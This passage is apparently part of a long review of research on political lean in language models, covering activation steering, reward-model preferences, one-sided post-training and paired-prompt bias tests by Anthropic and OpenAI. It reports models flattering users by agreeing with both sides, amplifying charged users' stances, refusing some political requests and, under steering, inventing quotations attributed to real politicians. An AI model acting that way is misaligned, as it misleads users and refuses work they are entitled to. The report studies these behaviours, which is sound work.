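The test is still good evidence that the lean matters, because the scores would not have changed in opposite directions if only the predictability of each profile counted. It is weaker evidence that right-wing opinions are inherently harder to learn. It also used only an 8-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

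### Errors toward the centre-right

Despite the left-leaning default, the trained models' predictions drifted toward the centre-right overall. Berdoz and colleagues placed the Swiss candidates on a map with a left-right axis and a liberal-conservative axis, then replaced each candidate's test answers with the trained model's predictions. Right-wing candidates moved left, while left-wing and centrist candidates moved right and toward the conservative end.

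Prediction errors alone would produce some of this drift. If a candidate takes the left-wing side on nearly every question, almost any wrong prediction moves that candidate to the right. The centrists' drift is harder to explain this way, because errors about them could go in either direction. The map also understates the errors, since 48 of the 60 answers used to place each candidate were the candidate's real answers.

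Adding conservative material to the training did not solve the problem. In another experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a set of only progressive arguments for and against each proposal for the first training stage, then a set of only conservative ones. Training on the progressive set sharply lowered right-wing candidates' scores, while training on the conservative set lowered left-wing candidates' scores by less. Neither set consistently raised the scores of candidates on its own side.

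One possible reason is that the slanted arguments gave many answers the wrong justification. A model of a conservative candidate had to learn conservative answers alongside progressive reasons, which would not help it predict the candidate's next answer. That doesn't explain why the right lost more than the left. The positions on the map drifted in much the same way with conservative arguments as with the original ones, so Berdoz and colleagues suspect that the underlying model causes the drift.

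### Finding a political direction inside a model

Activation steering pushes a model's internal activity along a direction that separates left-wing from right-wing text. *Steering Towards Fairness* reports that the political signal was strongest in the middle layers of the models it studied.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. She trained a classifier on the activity in each of the model's 32 layers to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Performance was close to chance in the earliest layers but strong and stable from layer 14 onward. Given a random tweet from each party, the classifier at layer 18 ranked the Republican's tweet as more Republican 94.5 per cent of the time.

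Pushing to either side again means replacing the activity h with h + αv, where v is the political direction, scaled to length one. Removing the direction instead replaces h with

h − (h · v)v

which deletes the part of the activity that lies along v. Tam tried both on 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues, with pushes equal to 15 to 30 per cent of the activity's overall size.

Some completions changed sides. After a leftward push, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for fair, universal coverage. After a rightward push, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed a warning about tax rises to a Republican congressman. Tam could not trace that quotation to him. The pushes often led the model to invent statements and attribute them to real people from the matching side, so successfully shifting a model's stance can make its answers less truthful.

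Other completions did not move in the direction Tam steered the model. When she steered it to the right, it still completed "Repealing Obamacare would" by describing harm to people with existing illnesses. When she steered it to the left, it called packing the Supreme Court a grave threat to democracy, which is more often a conservative argument. Tam gives examples but does not measure how far the answers moved, so the examples cannot show whether the left and right shifts were equal.

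Removing the direction did not make the model neutral either. A sentence about Bernie Sanders became a plain biographical description, but one about repealing Obamacare kept a left-leaning slant and one about Medicare for All became conservative. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, that partisanship may involve several directions, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed. If any of these is right, deleting one direction would not be enough to remove a default lean.

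### The same push in five languages

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested steering in five languages on the same Llama model. The researchers used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts to train a classifier on each of the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier words influence the next one. The best classifier was 90 per cent accurate.

They then changed the activity of the 256 most politically informative heads, a quarter of the total. The direction of the push for each head was the difference between its average activity on the two sets of texts, scaled to length one. In the main English test, the push was very strong, at 25 times the normal variation in activity along that direction.

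Answers to the Political Compass Test moved toward the chosen side under all 11 wordings of the English prompt, and the English-based directions also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The paper plots the new positions on the compass but does not compare the sizes of the left and right shifts. It also counts unusable answers, which show how much each push disrupted the model. The table gives the average number of unusable answers out of 62 statements.

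| Language | No steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

The liberal push left more than half of the Turkish statements without a usable answer, while in Romanian the conservative push caused far more failures than the liberal one. These differences more likely come from how the English-based directions interact with each language than from simple resistance to right-wing positions, which should have made the conservative push fail more often in every language. The missing answers also make the compass positions for Turkish and Romanian less reliable, since the quiz scores depend on fewer responses.

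### Firm views resist a push

Whether a push works may depend on how firmly the model holds its original view. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this mostly outside politics, using a direction in Llama 3 8B's internal activity that makes the model more likely to disagree with the user. For each topic, the user stated one view in some conversations, such as that cats are better than dogs, and the opposite view in others. A model that agrees with both views is accommodating the user, while one that agrees with only one has a view of its own.

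Steering reduced the model's agreement by 89 per cent on topics where it had agreed with both sides, but by only 14 per cent on established facts, such as that the Earth is round. Before steering, the model agreed with both kinds of statement more than 90 per cent of the time, so different starting levels of agreement do not explain the result.

Buchan then scored each topic by the lower of the model's two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. This score correlated with the effect of steering at r = 0.88 across 25 topics and r = 0.84 across 12 new ones. Some of the correlation may come from how the score is defined, because a model that already rejects one of the two statements has less agreement to lose.

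If political topics work the same way, a left-leaning model should resist rightward steering most on issues where it rejects the conservative position no matter who is asking. That would fit the finding that several assistants gave climate sceptics and believers nearly the same answers. The left-right asymmetry would then vary by issue, and an average over a whole questionnaire could hide strong resistance on a few issues. But Buchan pushed the model only toward disagreement, so the experiment does not show whether left-wing or right-wing views are firmer.

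How firmly the model holds to established facts also depends on the prompt. With a weaker push, agreement with those facts fell by only 3 per cent when the prompt was framed as a casual chat between friends, but it fell from 100 to 70 per cent when the prompt neutrally asked whether a statement was true. The same method had little effect on Mistral 7B, where agreement on the topics with no firm view fell only from 96 to 85 per cent.

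## What in training produces the lean, and does it make other positions harder to reach?

Most models lean left by default. The lean could come from pre-training text, from the example answers and preference judgements used in post-training, or from both. Most of the evidence points to post-training, though much of it is indirect. Developers can retrain a finished model to answer from the left or the right. In experiments, training a model toward one side can make the other side harder to reach, but a short round of further training reverses most of this effect.

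### Base models and assistants

The most direct test compares base models with assistants. Santurkar and colleagues included both in their early study, and *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* summarises the result as showing that base models were conservative and that training with human feedback shifted models to the left. "Conservative" is probably too strong, since most of the models that were not closest to liberals were closest to moderates. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, also attributes the lean to post-training, citing Rozado as well as Faulborn and colleagues.

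This comparison can mislead because a base model may answer almost at random, which would put its score near the centre of a balanced test whatever its training text contained. The model could have absorbed a left lean that only becomes visible once post-training teaches it to answer.

The mathematics of post-training shows how both stages could contribute. Developers usually reward the model for high-scoring answers and penalise it for drifting away from the model they started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of that trade-off:

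P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here P₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward model's score for it, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The number β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. With only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(β × the gap in scores).

Suppose a model starts out giving the left-wing answer 60 per cent of the time, the reward model scores that answer 0.1 higher, and β is 20. Training raises the odds of that answer from 1.5 to about 11, so the model gives it 92 per cent of the time. If the reward model instead scored the right-wing answer 0.1 higher, the figure would fall to 17 per cent. Under strong training, a small difference in reward scores affects the result more than the starting lean does.

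### What reward models prefer

*Identifying Political Bias in AI*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, describes the main evidence that reward models have a left-leaning preference. Suyash Fulay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues gave three open reward models more than 13,000 political statements written by GPT-3.5, and the models scored the left-leaning statements higher than the right-leaning ones.

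Fulay's team suspected that the lean in these reward models came from the human preference judgements used to train them. They trained new reward models on three datasets of factual and scientific information, after removing the small amount of explicitly political content. The models trained on each dataset still preferred left-leaning statements.

One possible explanation is that the factual datasets are themselves slanted. Another is that the underlying language models already associated truth with left-leaning views, and training on facts strengthened the association. The second explanation fits better with the result being the same for all three datasets. It would also make pre-training part of the cause, because a reward model is trained from a language model. But GPT-3.5 leans left itself and may have written more persuasive or more carefully qualified statements for the left, in which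 case the reward models were responding partly to writing quality.

Elle (2025, *Reward Model Perspectives*) tested seven open reward models and did not find that they favoured liberals. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 of the Pew survey questions. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using the alignment measure from Santurkar and colleagues. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme political views less well. The order of the groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

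The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Fulay's team measured which side gets the higher score, while Elle measured whose spread of answers the scores resemble. Suppose a reward model gives four options scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The conversion turns these into probabilities of 29, 26, 24 and 21 per cent. This nearly even spread resembles the answers of a group whose members disagree with one another, and is far from those of committed partisans, who mostly agree. The first option still gets the highest score every time, and post-training can turn that slight advantage into a strong preference.

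Elle also tried to steer the reward models by adding a description of the target group to the prompt. This hardly changed attainment, and most models matched the groups better without the description. If companies' reward models behave the same way, they may score a faithful right-wing persona by the same standards as an ordinary answer, and so discourage it during training. Elle did not train any assistants with these reward models, so this is only a possibility.

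Training can produce a one-sided model even when the people who rate answers disagree. Dierking and colleagues tested this with questions about cultural values. They trained reward models on simulated preferences that favoured one side on 100, 75 or 55 per cent of the questions, then used each reward model to train a copy of Llama 3.1. After the strongest training, the copies chose the favoured side on 92, 93 and 70 per cent of new questions respectively, so a 75 per cent majority had about the same effect as unanimity.

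In the same way, a modest left-leaning majority among raters could produce a strong left default, although the experiment doesn't show that real raters lean left. The exact percentages also warrant some caution because they compare the probabilities of the two answer letters. By the end of the strongest training, the models had partly stopped answering in the expected format, and the two letters made up only about 41 per cent of the total probability on average.

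Raters may also favour left-leaning answers without meaning to. Luca Rettenberger, who worked on the German study of model size, suggests in Communications of the ACM that developers train models to avoid controversy and that right-leaning views are often more contentious. If so, a rater could mark down a right-wing answer for seeming provocative even while agreeing with it.

### Larger models lean further left

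Exler and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored an average of 9 per cent to the left of centre on the German Wahl-O-Mat. Those with 32 billion scored 14 per cent, and larger ones 22 per cent. The comparison includes only seven models, and the largest were all versions of Llama. Llama 3 models were also about 3 points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size, so newer training methods or data may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

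*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found the same trend on the Political Compass Test in three model families. The 8-billion-parameter version of Aya Expanse gave answers scattered around the centre, depending on the language, while the 32-billion version was firmly left-libertarian in nearly all 14 languages. The trend was weaker or absent in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian.

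Exler and colleagues suspect that a slant in the training data explains why larger models show a stronger lean. But larger models also respond more to what the statements mean and answer more consistently across languages, so size may only make an existing lean easier to see. The trend also doesn't show which stage of training produced the lean, because a larger model can learn more from both pre-training and post-training. Comparing base and assistant versions at each size would be a better test.

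### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff argues that the lean is unavoidable if developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, a common summary of their aims. In practice, avoiding harm means refusing to produce hate speech, counteracting prejudice and including everyone, which are progressive priorities. Honesty means following evidence and expert consensus, which conflicts with climate change denial and doubts about vaccines, both more common on the far right. Values that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, are missing from developers' guidelines. On this view, researchers who call the left lean a bias are arguing against the purpose of the training.

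Hagendorff's argument is partly convincing. Goals such as avoiding harm are not politically neutral once someone has to decide what counts as harm, and Hagendorff can point to Fulay's finding that reward models trained only on facts still leaned left. The argument is less convincing when it moves from the claim that these goals favour the left to the claim that a model with these goals must lean left.

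That step depends on how Hagendorff describes the two sides. The paper cites research that links left-leaning people with openness and reflective thinking, and left-led governments with lower military spending, less inequality and longer lives. Hagendorff then judges these traits and outcomes by ethical theories that prioritize reducing harm and distributing resources fairly. The left does better almost by definition, because treating lower inequality or a smaller army as a moral gain already takes a side on questions that divide left and right. A conservative could agree that harm is bad but count abortion as a harm to the unborn child, or believe that a weak army makes war more likely.

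Without that assumption, the argument shows only that a progressive idea of harm produces a progressive model. Hagendorff comes close to granting this, acknowledging that current alignment could be called narrow in its focus on harm and fairness, and that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise community, authority and sacredness. If developers could choose those values instead, the lean results from their choice and is not inevitable.

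Honesty also settles too few political questions to support the argument. Whether the state should ever execute a murderer, unlike whether vaccines work, is not a factual question. When the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers chose questions that depend more on values than on facts, American readers still saw a left slant in most models' answers. Expert opinion doesn't always favour the left either. Many economists, for example, are sceptical of rent control, which left-wing parties support more often than right-wing ones do. Even if left-leaning people are more reflective on average, an honest model could not infer from that what the top rate of tax should be.

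Another problem is that OpenAI and Google both train their models to be safe and accurate, yet the models behave differently. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 usually gave only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always gave both sides. Hagendorff rejects neutrality as a goal because it would imply moral relativism or indifference to harm. That is a reasonable objection to treating vaccine denial as one view among many, but a much weaker objection to a model that sets out both sides of a debate about the electoral college.

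These objections do not refute the weaker claim that current ideas of harmlessness make a left lean likely unless developers work against it. Even a well-justified default need not stop a model from representing another view when a user asks for it.

### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether one-sided post-training damages that ability. Their main experiments used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of each model toward each side and tested it on questions left out of the training.

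The researchers measured the default by asking each question without mentioning either side and counting how often the model favoured the side its training had favoured. This share measures default collapse, the concentration of unsteered answers on one side. To test steerability, they told the model to answer according to one side and then, separately, according to the other. A simple measure of attainment counted a question only if the model chose the requested answer both times.

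The third measure, recognition, tests whether the model can pick which of the two answers expresses a described side, without having to adopt that view. Again, a question counts only if the model is right about both sides. A model that always picks the same answer scores zero on recognition and steerability, while one that guesses at random scores 25 per cent.

The political version used 719 Pew survey questions on which more than 65 per cent of very liberal Democrats took one side and more than 65 per cent of very conservative Republicans took the other. The researchers trained one copy on the liberal group's answers to 345 of the questions and another on the conservative group's answers to the same 345, then tested both on the remaining 374. Each figure in the table is an average over copies trained toward opposite sides, and the cultural results are for Llama 3.1.

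| Questions and stage | Trained side chosen by default | Recognition | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values, before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| Cultural values, after one-sided training | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| Cultural values, after recognition training | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Politics, before training | 50% | 13% | 46% |
| Politics, after one-sided training | 93% | 33% | 31% |
| Politics, after recognition training | 90% | 64% | 66% |

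Before training, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82 per cent of the political test questions and the conservative group's to 18 per cent, an average of 50. The 93 per cent after training is the average of how often the liberal copy gave liberal answers and the conservative copy gave conservative ones, so its baseline is 50 per cent, not 82. Neither copy can exceed 100 per cent, so each must have reached at least 86.

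The conservative copy went from 18 per cent conservative answers to at least 86, a rise of at least 68 points, while the liberal copy could gain only 18. Both ended close to their targets, so a strong left default did not prevent training from producing a conservative one.

The published political figures do not show steerability separately for the two copies. The nearest evidence comes from the cultural questions, where Llama began with a clear preference on five of the six pairs of values. On all five, steerability fell faster when the researchers trained the model against its initial preference than when they trained it toward that preference, although it ended near zero either way. If political training works the same way, training a left-leaning model to the right would reduce its steerability faster than training it further left.

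The loss was much smaller when models wrote their own answers. A judge model rated Llama's free text on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the requested side. When the researchers asked for the side that training had opposed, the score fell from 6.28 before training to 4.89 near the end. At that point, Llama could still argue for that side to some extent, but it almost never chose that side's answer from a list, and it passed the multiple-choice test of steerability on only 0.7 per cent of the cultural questions.

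A model can also have a one-sided default without losing much steerability. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The default became almost completely one-sided at every training strength, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent under the weakest training and fell below 25 per cent under the strongest.

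Companies train assistants for many goals at once, so these figures can't predict how much steerability a commercial model has lost. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found released assistants less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks. This suggests that steerability also falls outside controlled experiments, but it doesn't show that political training is the cause.

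### Restoring steerability without changing the default

A model instructed to take the other side may fail because it cannot identify the answer that side would give, or it may identify the answer and still not give it. On the cultural questions, in most cases where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the other side's answer, which suggests the first problem was more common.

To test this, the researchers took the Llama copies that had lost nearly all their steerability and trained them only on recognition questions covering both sides, with no instructions to adopt a view. Steerability rose to 95 per cent on new questions, but the copies still chose the originally trained side by default 90 per cent of the time.

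Recognition training teaches the model to connect a description of a side with an answer. The default could survive this training because an ordinary question contains no such description. A steering prompt does, so the model can use what it has learned. Dierking and colleagues accept that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and that this may partly explain the gain. The default did shift in one of the 12 copies, where the trained side's share fell to 35 per cent.

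Recognition training also worked on politics, raising steerability from 31 to 66 per cent, above the model's original 46 per cent. But the political results fit less well with the explanation that a model becomes harder to steer because it loses the ability to recognise both sides' answers. Before any training, the model could follow both sides on 46 per cent of the questions but recognise both sides' answers on only 13 per cent, so on at least a third of the questions it could be steered despite failing the recognition test. One-sided training then lowered steerability but raised recognition, which should have fallen if the explanation were right.

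The 13 per cent is also lower than random guessing would produce, so the model probably tended to pick the same answer whichever group the prompt described. Recognition training may have helped mainly by making its answers depend on that description. Either way, training could reduce the model's initial difficulty with one or both groups.

Dierking and colleagues also propose preventing default collapse in the first place. A developer chooses a target mix of positions, and the training objective penalises the model for departing from it. In theory, the model then gives side s in proportion to

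R(s)^(1 − α) × q(s)^α

where R(s) is that side's share under ordinary reward training, q(s) is its share in the target mix, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. If ordinary training would produce 95 per cent left-wing answers and the target is an even split, an α of 0.5 gives 81 per cent and an α of 0.9 gives 57 per cent. The method changes how often each side appears but keeps the relative probabilities of the answers within a side. In two early tests on cultural values, it moved the default closer to the target while the model still learned a separate preference. The researchers have not yet shown that it preserves steerability, and they did not test it on politics.

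### Does the default predict which way a model is easier to push?

If models were always harder to move away from their defaults than further toward them, a left lean alone would explain resistance to right-wing positions. Miehling and colleagues looked for this asymmetry in six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft, using 32 traits such as agreeableness and political liberalism. They listed one or more statements in the system prompt as principles to follow, then asked the model whether it would make other statements about the same trait.

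Most models moved further when the principles called for less of a trait than when they called for more. With a single principle, the steerability index of Llama 3 8B on political traits averaged 0.17 for more of the trait and 0.50 for less. "More" and "less" don't correspond to right and left, because their political direction depends on the trait. The index measures displacement, so it also depends on where a model starts, and Phi-3 mini started almost at one end of the scale for openness. Adding principles usually moved the models further, but sometimes moved Phi-3 medium less. The benchmark shows that steerability is uneven, but its averages don't separate the effect of a skewed default from real resistance to steering.

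Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) offer a better way to separate them in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked each question with no cue, with a cue favouring option A and with a matching cue favouring option B. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group. They tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with and without reasoning.

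The three question sets were a triage task about which of two groups to save from death, a test of social stereotypes, and a collection of everyday dilemmas. None was about party politics. The cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 1 to 3 points when the researchers repeated a question without a cue.

Blandfort and colleagues measured displacement toward each option as a change in log-odds:

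s = log(odds with the cue) − log(odds without it)

The asymmetry is the difference in s between the two options. Log-odds give more weight to movement near the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 68. This makes a ceiling effect less likely to look like resistance.

Many models that had no clear preference by default were still easier to push one way than the other. This happened in 44.4 per cent of the neutral triage cases and 39.3 per cent of the neutral stereotype cases, where a case is one combination of model, question topic and cue. Correcting for the large number of tests lowered these figures to 43.0 and 28.6 per cent. A model in the middle has equal room to move in either direction, so its starting position can't explain these differences. A politically balanced default would therefore not guarantee that a model is equally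 easy to steer left and right.

Where models had a preference, its effect depended on the kind of question. In the triage task, they were somewhat easier to push further toward their preference (a correlation of +0.26). On stereotypes and everyday dilemmas, they were easier to push away from it (−0.37 and −0.36). For example, models tended to associate negative traits with poor people, but a cue against this stereotype moved them more than a cue in its favour. Across all three sets, the strength of a model's default explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in how much more easily it moved in one direction than the other.

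Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. In one triage question, DeepSeek V3.2 preferred to save six old people over five young ones, but when the prompt favoured the old, it chose the young in six of eight runs. Among triage cases with a clear default, 26.1 per cent of significant effects went the wrong way when the cue opposed the default, compared with 13.1 per cent when the cue supported it. GPT-5.2 without reasoning produced many of these reversals. They were rare in the everyday dilemmas.

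If models react similarly in politics, some attempts to move a left-leaning model to the right would push it further left. That seems uncommon when the cue is an explicit party identity, since all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved right when the cue was a conservative Republican identity. It could be more common with indirect cues, because the reversals on the moral questions came most often from survey results and weak hearsay.

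## Do deployed assistants serve left- and right-leaning requests equally well?

Companies' own tests suggest that most leading assistants give similar help to users who want the left-wing case and those who want the right-wing case. But Anthropic found large differences in how a 2025 Meta model handled the two sides, and OpenAI found that emotionally charged liberal questions distorted its models' answers more than charged conservative ones. Independent checks are few and small. Equal help is also weak evidence about default lean, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when nobody assigns it a side.

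Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Tests that make a model name a candidate therefore cover a rare use.

### Pairs of opposing requests

In a paired-prompt test, researchers give a model the same task on the same topic twice, once from each side, and compare the answers. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, an article on the method, the two tasks are to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and to argue that it weakens healthcare. If a model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, a user who sees only one of the answers wouldn't notice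 anything wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the best-documented version of this test. A grader checks each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether each answer acknowledges the opposing view, for example with a sentence beginning "however", and whether the model refuses the request.

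This is closer to a test of attainment than of displacement, because it measures how well a model fulfills each side's request, regardless of where the model started. But the grader compares the two answers with each other, not with a target such as an essay by a committed conservative, so two equally mediocre essays could pass.

### Anthropic's scores

Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes, summaries of supporting research and requests for the model's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own.

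| Model | Even-handed pairs | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides unequally in about 80 pairs and Llama 4 in about 460. Anthropic regards the top four models as similar. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair because Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores.

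The published scores also don't show which side a model favours. An unequal pair counts against a model whichever side got the better answer, so Llama 4's 460 pairs could mostly favour the left, mostly favour the right or divide evenly. Sorting the grader's judgements by side could reveal any such lean.

The averages for hedging and refusals also don't show whether a model treated both sides equally. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged the opposing view in 35 per cent of its answers, which could mean 35 per cent for each side or 50 per cent for one and 20 for the other. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent, Grok 4 in 34 and Llama 4 in 31. Anthropic treats a higher figure as better, but a user who wants a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it. Refusal rates were almost zero for Grok 4, 3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 5 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 9 per cent for Llama 4.

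Besides its system prompt, Anthropic uses what it calls character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that fit a written list of traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is acknowledging the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views, which partly answers Hagendorff's point that developers' guidelines leave out values conservatives emphasise. A third is avoiding rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. This trait is in tension with a test full of requests for persuasive essays, and a model that applied it more readily to one side's requests would score badly.

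Newer Claude models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results without a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5, so the number of unequal pairs fell from about 69 to 23. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The gains came mainly from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. These tasks require a model to take a side, so unequal effort is probably easier to see than in a balanced analysis.

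Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. By October, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 99 per cent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

So few failures remain that the test can hardly distinguish between good models. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions in 2025, which lets outsiders repeat the test but also lets developers train on the same prompts, deliberately or by accident. Testing models on new pairs of prompts would show whether the improvement extends beyond the published ones.

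### Models as judges

Sonnet 4.5 may have favoured its own answers when grading, but it can't have done so heavily, since it ranked Gemini, Grok and another Claude model above itself. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample, the two graders agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent agreement between human graders in a similar exercise.

Much of the 92 per cent agreement would be expected by chance, because most pairs passed. If each grader passed about 90 per cent of pairs at random, they would agree on about 82 per cent. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.6.

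The two graders' even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86 across models. Llama 4 probably accounts for much of this correlation, because it scored so far below the others. In the main results, it contributes nearly four-fifths of the variance among the six models. The correlation is therefore good evidence that Llama 4 did worse, but weak evidence about how the other five rank.

The graders also differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had requested. Claude's stricter reading seems right for this purpose, because a user who requests an argument and gets a polite acknowledgement has received less help than one who gets the argument. But the 66 per cent therefore depends partly on how a grader treats evasion.

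Agreement between graders can't rule out a bias they share. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both leaned left on every test Törnberg and Schimmel gave them. If a grader finds left-wing arguments more convincing, it may accept a poorly supported left-wing essay as equal to a well-supported right-wing one, and another grader with the same lean would agree. Models and people often disagreed about political slant in earlier work by the Stanford and Dartmouth team, which supports this concern. Having Democrats and Republicans grade a few hundred pairs without knowing which model wrote them would be a better check than adding another model as a grader.

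The closest thing to an independent replication is a very small test by The Stochastic Parrot, a website run by AI. It gave 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts to Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and two models from other companies. A judge from outside Anthropic found the two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. Even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 90 per cent, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the 99 per cent figure. When the site repeated some prompts, it found stronger signs of unequal answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, which it retested on only one pair.

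The Swedish study of writing tasks, from Chalmers University of Technology, is also independent of the companies and far larger. But it recorded only which side each text took, so it can show whether a model complied with an assignment but not whether the model argued equally well for both sides.

### Neutral and charged questions at OpenAI

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI scored each answer individually. It used about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The neutral prompt on the US border is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged liberal version, the user asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. In the charged conservative version, the user complains that the country is "being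 invaded" and asks why the military isn't protecting it.

GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scored each answer from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased, on five kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | What the model does |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's viewpoint, beyond correcting facts |
| User escalation | Repeats and amplifies the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presents political opinions as its own |
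| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasises one side when the user hasn't requested a one-sided answer |
| Political refusal | Declines a political question without a valid reason |

OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones, usually in the form of personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so the scale is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is unbiased.

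Strongly liberal prompts pulled answers away from objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did in every family of models OpenAI tested. The score measures how far an answer is from an ideal of objectivity. It doesn't measure how far the answer moved from the model's default, how fully it adopted a position the user requested, or which direction it leaned. But escalation was common and the models rarely dismissed the user, so they probably went along with angry liberals more often than with angry conservatives.

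That is the opposite of what happened when users stated a party, but it fits the earlier results for loaded wording and simulated debates. Charged questions, loaded wording and simulated debates all give the model claims and values to respond to, not just a party label.

The prompts could also produce the difference. The liberal border question mentions dying children and an accusation of racism, while the conservative one mentions an invasion and a loss of control, and there is no evidence that the two are equally provocative or accurate. Anthropic's pairs avoid some of this problem by holding the task constant, but they are milder than what angry users write. A useful test would pair charged prompts that match in tone and type of claim.

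OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most responses aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If politics made up the same share of ChatGPT's responses as of Claude's US conversations, fewer than one in 500 political answers would show bias.

That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5's one-sided answers to policy questions, some of which remained one-sided without the Washington Post's instructions. The models, questions and definitions of bias differ. Much of what Anthropic counts as political use is following the news, researching policy or dealing with government services, which seldom requires the model to take a side. OpenAI's estimate describes how often an average user encounters bias, not how a model responds when asked whether to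 abolish the electoral college.

### Meta's Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and it blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. Meta said it had made the model more willing to present both sides of a contested issue without passing judgement. By its own count, Llama 4 refused less than 2 per cent of prompts on these topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean about half as often.

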